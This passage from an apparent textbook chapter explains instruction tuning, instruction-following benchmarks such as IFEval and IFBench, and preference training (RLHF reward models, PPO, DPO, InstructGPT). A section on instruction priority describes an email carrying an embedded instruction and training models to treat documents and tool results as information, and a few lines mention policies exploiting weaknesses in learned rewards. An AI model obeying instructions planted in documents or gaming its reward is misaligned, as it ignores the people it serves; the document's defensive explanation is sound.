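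This is strong evidence that base models have some ability to follow instructions, though the standard of comparison was low. The comparison model was small and tuned on only 1,030 examples, and the researchers considered only one of the three sample answers from the rule-based version really good. Response tuning also did worse than ordinary tuning with both models, so the instructions did help.

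### Labels, examples and lucky guesses

Scores on unseen tasks can rise even if a model makes little use of its instructions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) removed most of the content from the task definitions and retrained a small version of Tk-Instruct, the model built on Super-NaturalInstructions. They kept only the list of allowed answers for classification tasks and deleted the entire definition for most other tasks. These models scored almost as well as models trained on the full definitions.

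In another experiment, the researchers gave the model worked examples whose answers were wrong but in the right format. With 50 or fewer training examples per task, the wrong answers did hardly any harm. Correct examples gave a slight advantage once there were 200 per task.

A program that picked at random from the allowed answers to each classification task would be right 42.6% of the time. The untuned model was right only 12.8% of the time, mainly because only 27% of its outputs were allowed answers. Tuning on a single example per task raised that share to 97% and accuracy to 43%. Almost all of the improvement could therefore have come from learning to give one of the allowed answers. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

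These results seem to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that FLAN did substantially worse on new tasks if they trained it without instructions, but the two studies used different prompts. When Kung and Peng removed the definitions, each prompt still contained two worked examples, which often make it clear what to do. FLAN's zero-shot prompts had no examples, so usually only the instruction identified the task. When Wei and colleagues gave FLAN up to 16 worked examples along with the instruction, scores improved in every cluster of tasks and varied less between templates. Both studies are consistent with instructions mattering most when the prompt gives few other clues to the task.

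Kung and Peng's main experiments used a model with 770 million parameters, and the largest model they tested had 7 billion. When they repeated the test of definitions on that larger model, LLaMA-7B, full definitions gave an advantage of about three points. They also note that base models may understand instructions to some degree before tuning, which their experiments could not detect.

### Format, knowledge and reasoning

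Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenged the hypothesis using tests with right answers. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the first copy got 14.7% right and the second got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging the same answers with LIMA's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA-tuned copy 84.4% of the time and the maths-tuned copy 0.24% of the time, so a judge can evidently reward an assistant's style even when its maths is wrong.

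They then sorted the maths-tuned model's mistakes by type, again using GPT-4o. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning kept falling with more data. Across several models and kinds of task, the score P was related to the number of training examples D by a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

With b constant, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor. This pattern fitted the results up to the full 7,500 GSM8K training problems, but it can't continue forever because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

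Instruction tuning can also teach a model new facts, though the model may be less reliable at using them to answer harder questions. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ended, and tuned the model on a question about each. One question was which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). They then tested it on those questions and on harder ones that build on the same facts, such as who that artist's father is. It answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the harder ones correctly. When they first tuned it on older questions that need several steps, it got 81% and 55%.

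The direct questions mostly test memory, since the model had trained on them. The harder questions are better evidence that it could use the new facts, but the earlier tuning had used the same layout for answers, so part of the benefit may have come from familiarity with the format. Still, the model clearly learned some facts during tuning, so the strict version of the hypothesis, that tuning adds no knowledge, is false. Zhou and colleagues made the weaker claim that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining.

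Much of the dispute is about what such phrases mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to replace them with a quantity. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they asked how long a computer program P has to be to reach the target with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P, \theta) \ge \delta\}$$

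The length includes any prompts, training examples or parameter changes in the program, but not the model or standard software. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that a base model lets short programs do many tasks that would otherwise need long ones. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound on it.

None of the three base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used got more than 29.6% of GSM8K problems right before adaptation, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did hardly any better. So they accept Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that small amounts of data do not bring a model to its highest possible score, but they don't think this refutes the hypothesis.

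They also separated the effects of the two stages of training. The best GSM8K score they could get from the Olmo3-7B network with no prior training was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the base model. But the base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach that score. For the tuned version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The developers had included GSM8K's training problems in that tuning, which could explain part of the effect.

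This definition makes the argument clearer, but it also makes the hypothesis a matter of degree. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. A short program may also have been hard to find, since its length does not measure the search that produced it.

Most of these findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. A model can learn an assistant's style from a few examples and keep improving at maths with thousands. The studies do disagree about whether later training can create an ability or only bring one out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the strongest position, that no amount of later training can elicit an ability the model did not acquire in its original training. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues instead that good enough demonstrations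 may teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

Raghavendra and colleagues' maths results can't settle whether training created a new ability. A base model that solves a type of problem once in fifty attempts already has the ability in some sense, and training may only make it succeed more often. To show that training created the ability, researchers would have to show that the base model fails with every reasonable prompt and number of attempts, which is difficult.

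Instruction tuning may also matter less for reasoning than the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that a little instruction tuning was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and that its reasoning then improved through reinforcement learning.

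### When the request leaves the task open

Users give instructions in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. Someone who writes "Make this shorter" hasn't specified how much shorter or which parts matter. A human assistant might ask, but datasets such as FLAN's pair every instruction with an answer, so training on them gives the model no practice in asking for clarification.

A test by Kung and Peng gives some idea of what happens when a request contains too little information. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, each with a definition and one worked example, then cut the definitions down as before. On classification tasks, where the list of allowed answers remained, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 41.7%. On tasks that require writing, where only the worked example remained, the ROUGE-L score (overlap with a reference answer) fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

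The larger drop makes sense. If the only clue is an example that turns "The train to Leeds left at nine" into "When did the train to Leeds leave?", the task could be to turn any statement into a question, to ask about times, or to write a question that the statement answers. A list of labels narrows the possibilities much more. But sensible answers to the wrong reading also score low on ROUGE-L, so the drop doesn't mean the answers were bad in themselves. The model is from 2023, and newer ones may guess better, but no model can reliably recover information the user has left out.

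### Wording and layout

A model can fail to follow a clear request because the wording or layout differs from its training examples. This may be why T0 scored poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions.

Kung and Peng looked more closely at this result. On the classification tasks, only 64.6% of its outputs were allowed answers, and its accuracy was 34.0%, worse than random guessing. They then restricted the model so that it could only choose among the allowed answers. Accuracy rose to 51.3%, ahead of the small Tk-Instruct they compared it with, which scored 47.1% under the same restriction. T0 had seemed much worse at these tasks than it was, because the prompts did not lead it to answer in the expected form. (This doesn't make T0's training better, since the Tk-Instruct in this comparison had only 770 million parameters and had trained on ten examples per task.)

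The same problem affects software that uses a model's output. A program that needs data in JSON, a standard format, may stop working if the answer begins with a friendly sentence, even though a person would hardly notice the difference. Tests of instruction following therefore often report both a strict and a loose score. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of correct JSON after "Sure, here is the answer:", which passes under loose scoring but fails under strict scoring.

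Some formatting details make no difference as long as they are the same in training and use. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" in their chat template with "A" and "B", their conclusions did not change.

### Many constraints at once

People often attach constraints to a request, such as a word limit or a list of points to mention. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, the test Apertus 1.5's developers used, in which a program checks whether answers meet such constraints. It has about 500 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as length, capital letters and required keywords. The score can be the share of constraints that a model meets or the share of prompts where it meets all of them. An answer that meets two out of three constraints earns partial credit on the first measure and none on the second.

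The two can be far apart. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n of them with this probability:

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

If a model follows each constraint 90% of the time, and the constraints are independent, it follows all five constraints in a prompt only 59% of the time. Real constraints are not independent, since a word limit makes it harder to include ten keywords, but the calculation shows why long lists of conditions are hard to follow completely.

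Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, collected answers from five open models, all now old, to prompts with up to five constraints each. Qwen-72B met every constraint on 26% of prompts, Llama-3.1-405B on 21%, Tulu-3-70B on 15%, Yi-34B on 10% and Llama3-8B on 6%. Qwen-72B did better than the much larger Llama-3.1-405B, so size alone did not ensure that a model followed its instructions.

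Scores on IFEval itself had been much higher. *Eureka* (2024) found that the strongest models in each family met all the constraints on 80–82% of IFEval's prompts. Pyatkin and colleagues noted that by 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, and that the models' skill did not extend to other types.

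To check, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. The prompts came from unreleased WildChat conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its prompt. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. Those models have since been replaced, so the result shows the gap between the two tests in 2025, not what current models can do.

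The gap is not purely a sign of overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints. An experiment in training their own models gives more direct evidence of overfitting. They trained on constraints such as "at most N sentences", rewarding the model when a program confirmed that it complied. In one version, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. This model consistently did worse than one trained on the test's range. A person who had learned to count sentences would not need separate practice with smaller numbers. Training on a wider range than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

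More varied training also helped with new constraints. The full method raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model's score from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which tests new constraints. The model still failed more than half of IFBench.

Following instructions precisely also seems to be an exception to the rule that a few good examples are enough. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared small, carefully selected datasets with the full datasets they came from. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full data did better on IFEval. This conflicts with a broad reading of LIMA, though Zhou and colleagues measured whether people liked the answers and did not check sentence counts or keywords.

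A high score for compliance does not guarantee a useful answer either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached 26.6% on IFEval with a network with no prior training, presumably because nonsense can satisfy a limit on length. A simple program also cannot check many conditions people care about, such as a friendly tone. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* describes one alternative, FollowBench, which covers style and content as well as format. The 2026 paper uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so its FollowBench scores depend on that model's judgement.

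### Requirements spread over several turns

People add and change requirements during a conversation, and the assistant has to keep track of which ones still apply. All its earlier answers also stay in the prompt, including any mistaken ones it gave because it misunderstood the request at the start.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with ten live conversations. They had trained LIMA on single exchanges, and in six of the conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three turns. In one, the user asked for a story about travelling in time to see the Apollo 11 landing, then a fuller description of the scene, and then a one-sentence summary. The summary mostly repeated the story's opening line and left out the fuller description.

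The researchers then added 30 conversations to the 1,000 training examples and tuned the model again. Failures dropped from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent answers rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Zhou and colleagues saw this as further support for their hypothesis, since 30 conversations could hardly teach a model to converse from nothing. But the test covered only ten conversations, and the new model still made odd mistakes. It gave a story about ancient Egypt a title about alien visitors, although the story had no aliens. When the user objected, the model generated a reply that accepted the objection but still described the story as a play on the idea of aliens.

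Later models have trained on far more conversations, but longer exchanges were still harder for them in 2025. The model described in *VerIF* (2025) scored 84.5% on IFEval but 54.0% at the third turn of Multi-IF, which tests instructions given over several turns. The two tests use different prompts, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference. Training data may also contribute, since long conversations were rare even in Apertus 1.5's much larger collection.

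### Whose instruction counts

Several people may contribute text to the same conversation. Suppose a company runs an assistant with the standing instruction "Always answer in English." A user asks it to summarise an email, and the email ends with "Please reply in German by Friday." The assistant should write an English summary that mentions the deadline, rather than a reply in German.

People find this easy because they know who is speaking to whom. A language model receives the company's instruction s, the user's request u and the email d as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts an answer y from all of them:

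$$p_\theta(y \mid s, u, d)$$

Nothing in this formula gives s more authority than d. Conventional software usually keeps commands and data separate, so a spreadsheet does not carry out a sentence typed into a cell. With instruction tuning, any text in the prompt could be an instruction, which makes the interface flexible but also causes the conflict.

Chat templates help by marking where each piece of text came from, but a marker is only another token. Hewitt and colleagues' test with "A" and "B" suggests that a marker gets its meaning from training, not from the word inside it.

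Developers can therefore train a model on an order of priority. Typically, the standing instructions of whoever runs the service come first and the user's requests second. Documents and results from tools come last, and the model should treat them as information. Training uses conversations in which these sources disagree, with answers that follow the one of higher rank. For example:

- The system message says to answer in English, the user asks for French, and the correct answer is in English.
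- The system message says to answer in French, the user asks for English, and the correct answer is in French.

A model that always chose English would get the second example wrong, and one that always obeyed the latest instruction would get both wrong. To reduce its loss on both, the model must use the markers. The training data also needs many cases without conflict, such as a system message that asks for English and a user who asks for bullet points. Otherwise the model could learn to ignore users whenever there is a system message.

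A strict order is still too crude for some ordinary requests. If a user says "Follow the steps in the attached document", the model should follow the document's instructions because the user has adopted them. It has to distinguish this request from one to translate or summarise the same document. Examples of conflicting instructions about language may not teach it that distinction, just as training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did not fully prepare a model for shorter limits.

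An order of priority also cannot settle a conflict within a single message. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of asking for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once, which makes a good recipe almost impossible to write. They found that many models favored the quality of the recipe, while models trained with their method tended to favor the constraint.

The reward they used helps to explain why. In simplified form, it is a weighted sum over the constraints in the prompt:

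$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Here rᵢ records whether the answer met constraint i, and wᵢ is that constraint's weight. No term measures the recipe's quality. The Tülu model that improved so much on IFEval and IFBench fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares whole answers. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward based on people's preferences, since no simple program can check whether a recipe is good.

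## How human comparisons become a training signal

Someone who bakes can usually say which of two tiramisu recipes is better, even though no simple program can. Preference training starts from judgements like this. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

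### Why compare answers when people can write them

The method comes from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise success but not demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for training.

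People can write good answers to most prompts, and instruction tuning works well when they do. One reason to use comparisons as well is that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For example, reading two summaries of a contract and choosing one takes less time than writing a third.

The other reason is that the loss used to train on demonstrations does not distinguish important errors from unimportant ones, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Suppose a demonstration contains the word "large" and the year 1969. If the model gives "large" a probability of 10% and puts the other 90% on "big", that token adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. Giving 1969 a probability of 10% and putting the rest on 1968 adds the same amount,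 even though the wrong year would mislead a reader and the change from "large" to "big" would go unnoticed.

Imitation also reproduces the mix of quality in the demonstrations. If a third of them are sloppy and nothing in the prompt indicates which, the model that minimises the loss writes sloppy answers a third of the time. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

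When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations, training beyond the first pass worsened the loss on held-out demonstrations but improved people's ratings of the model's answers. The researchers trained for 16 passes.

Much of the information in a human comparison is in how the winning answer differs from the losing one. Fine-tuning only on the winning answers discards that information and treats each winner as just another demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts and found no significant improvement over the model they had started from.

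Using the whole comparison made a large difference in the earlier summarisation work. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger but trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43%. Models trained on comparisons also wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training for models with 6.7 billion parameters.

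### The three stages of InstructGPT

InstructGPT applied the same method to the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. About 40 contractors supplied the human part of the data, and training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, models wrote several answers each and contractors ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
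3. For about 31,000 prompts, nobody wrote or ranked anything. The fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to raise the scores.

Each ranking covered between 4 and 9 answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the whole set gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million, minus any ties. Ranking nine answers takes far less work than making 36 separate comparisons.

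The pairs are not independent, however. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, and each answer appears in K − 1 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs and trained on each one separately, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

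### Turning choices into scores

Suppose a tenant asks a language model for an email to her landlord about a broken boiler. In draft A, she complains at length without mentioning the boiler. In draft B, she asks for a repair. In draft C, she also says when someone will be at home. Contractors can rank these drafts, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one.

The reward model supplies the number. It is a language model whose last layer, which would normally give probabilities for the next token, has been replaced by one that outputs a single score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. Instead, the researchers assume a relationship between scores and choices that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952:

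$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the predicted probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b. It is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when a's score is higher by 1, and 88% when a's score is higher by 2. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

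Training then chooses the reward model's parameters φ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write y_w for the answer that won a comparison, y_l for the one that lost, and Δ for the winner's score minus the loser's:

$$\Delta = r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l), \qquad L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\,[\,\log \sigma(\Delta)\,]$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher, and about 1.31 if it scores the loser 1 point higher. D is now a distribution over prompts, pairs of answers, and judges' choices. As with any training objective, the loss directly constrains only what D covers, which here means the scores for the kinds of answers that someone compared.

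The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every draft of the tenant's email would leave every predicted choice unchanged, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The difference between two answers' scores reflects how consistently judges prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. If 73% of judges prefer C to B, the loss on that pair is lowest when C scores about 1 point higher. Correcting a typo can therefore produce a larger difference than correcting a medical dose, if every judge notices the first correction and only some notice the second.

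The formula can't represent every pattern of choices. If 73% of judges prefer B to A and 73% prefer C to B, it has to predict that 88% prefer C to A. If most judges preferred A to C, no set of scores would fit. When judges are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the difference between the scores grows, without limit. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted preference at 95%.

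InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a model with 175 billion, because training a larger reward model was less stable. In a cross-validation test, such reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose other rankings were in the training data. Two contractors agreed with each other at about the same rate.

### Raising the score without moving too far

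In the third stage, the language model becomes a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer y a probability π(y | x). The simplest aim would be the highest average score. But a policy that cared about nothing else would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer to each prompt, and the scores come from a model that has seen only certain kinds of answers. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

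$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π_ref is a fixed reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

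Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. For InstructGPT, people's ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with either no penalty or a β of 2.

This objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, leave x out of the notation and define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

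$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Now put this into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

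Z does not depend on π, so only a smaller KL term can raise the right-hand side. That term reaches its minimum, zero, only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β).

For the landlord email, suppose the reference model writes draft A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that the drafts' rewards are 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

| | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
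|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Draft B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Draft C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL from the reference | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

With β = 1, the weights before normalising are 0.6, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74. They add up to about 2.15, and dividing by that total gives the column in the table. The policy now writes B most often, even though C has the highest reward, because C started from a much lower probability. Halving β doubles the exponents and makes C the most common draft. An answer to which the reference gives no probability at all would stay at zero however high its reward, since multiplying zero by anything leaves zero. (Language models rarely give an answer exactly zero, but many good answers are so improbable that the model would practically never write them.)

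The optimum depends on r and β only through their ratio, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds between two answers by e⁵⁰, a number with 22 digits. The policy would then almost always produce the top-scoring answer. But this assumes unlimited training and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. InstructGPT's training was short, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to where the model ended up.

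### Learning by trial with PPO

The exact solution is impractical to compute because Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a language model can produce far too many. OpenAI instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that moves toward the optimum by trial and error.

In each round, the policy writes answers to 512 prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward from each point in an answer. Training then raises the probability of tokens where the result was better than the estimate and lowers it where the result was worse. PPO limits each step by removing the incentive to move a token's probability more than about 20% from what it was when the policy wrote the answer. The updated policy then writes a new batch of answers.

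Training InstructGPT this way used about 256,000 answers, roughly eight per prompt. The algorithm has to sample answers because the reward applies to finished text. Choosing a token is a discrete step, so the score can't be differentiated back through the text to the model's parameters.

Besides the policy, the reinforcement learning step needs the reference model, the reward model and the value function, and it spends much of its time generating text. It still used far less computation than GPT-3's original training, about 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 3,640.

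### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the rearranged equation above, which expresses a reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. The awkward term β log Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels:

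$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\right)$$

The table provides a check. With β = 1, draft C's probability rose by a factor of 3.43 and draft B's by a factor of 1.26. The logarithms of these factors are 1.23 and 0.23, and they differ by 1, the same as the difference in reward. The change in a policy's probabilities therefore contains the same information as the scores.

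So instead of fitting a reward model to people's choices, DPO fits the policy to them directly. It gives each answer a score s, based on how far the model in training, π_θ, has moved from the reference, and puts these scores into the reward model's loss:

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

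Each step raises the probability of the winning answer and lowers that of the losing one. The score s acts as an implicit reward, and a pair counts for more when the losing answer has the higher reward. If the winner's reward is higher by 2, the pair has a weight of 0.12, but if the loser's is higher by 2, the weight is 0.88. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate and produce poor text.

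The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may not be in the data.

### Fixed pairs and fresh answers

PPO and DPO have the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different answers. Basic DPO uses pairs of answers collected before training. If contractors compared only drafts A and B, the DPO loss has no term for draft C, and any change in C's probability is a side effect of training on A and B. Under PPO, a model that writes C 10% of the time would soon produce it during training and receive a score for it.

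The score for a new answer such as C comes from the reward model, not a person, and the model may never have been trained on a draft like it. Getting human judgements of new answers requires asking people for more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training and found that it improved the results, partly because it stopped the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models that had completed only the first stage of training, with some from later models.

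*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), classifies training methods mainly by this distinction. "Off-policy" methods learn from text supplied from outside, and "on-policy" methods learn from what the current model writes. According to the survey, outside text can introduce behaviour that the model would not yet reliably produce, while the model's own text lets training improve what it actually does. The choice is therefore less one-sided than the example of draft C suggests. If the model almost never writes a good email, PPO has little to reinforce, and a fixed pair containing a good one can help.

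In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Both methods trained the same 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. In a smaller test, the true reward came from a program that rates film reviews as positive or negative. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO for the same KL, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since both methods optimise the same objective, that result mostly shows how hard PPO is to run well.

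These experiments do not settle which method is better. The models had at most about 6 billion parameters, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers set up PPO. On general dialogue, the PPO-trained model they tried did no better than an untuned one, so it was not a meaningful competitor. The experiments did show that a much simpler method can work, which has probably mattered more for its adoption than a few points of win rate.

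### What InstructGPT gained

Results from 2022 supported the use of preference training. On prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

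Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 measures the effect of the whole training procedure, including the demonstrations. GPT-3 often did not attempt the task. For example, it answered a request for a frog story with more requests. Supervised fine-tuning alone would fix much of this. A better measure of what human comparisons add is InstructGPT's win rate against the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, which was about 73%. That gain is still large, even though nobody wrote new answers for the model to copy at this stage.

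OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. But both versions also lost about 70% of their comparisons with the model trained only on demonstrations, so much of their disadvantage doesn't come from the lack of preference training. Ouyang and colleagues say the main reason is that the public datasets contain few of the open-ended requests that customers sent.

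The later training stages improved results on TruthfulQA much more with one prompt than with another. The benchmark contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative 25% of the time, compared with 27% after training on demonstrations and 69% for InstructGPT. When the prompt also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the figures were 24%, 21% and 32%, respectively. With this second prompt, InstructGPT often declined to answer, which counted as truthful but not informative.

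### What it lost on other tasks

Preference training made the model worse at some tasks that rarely appeared in customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a model behave as people want. The table shows zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
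|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Some of the loss occurred before reinforcement learning. On DROP, most of it had already appeared in the model trained only on demonstrations. On reading comprehension and translation, PPO caused most of the loss. The PPO models started from slightly different supervised models, so the columns are not exact steps in one process.

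The repair was to keep some of the original training going. During PPO, the researchers mixed in text from GPT-3's training data and added its log-probability to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\,[\log \pi(z)]$$

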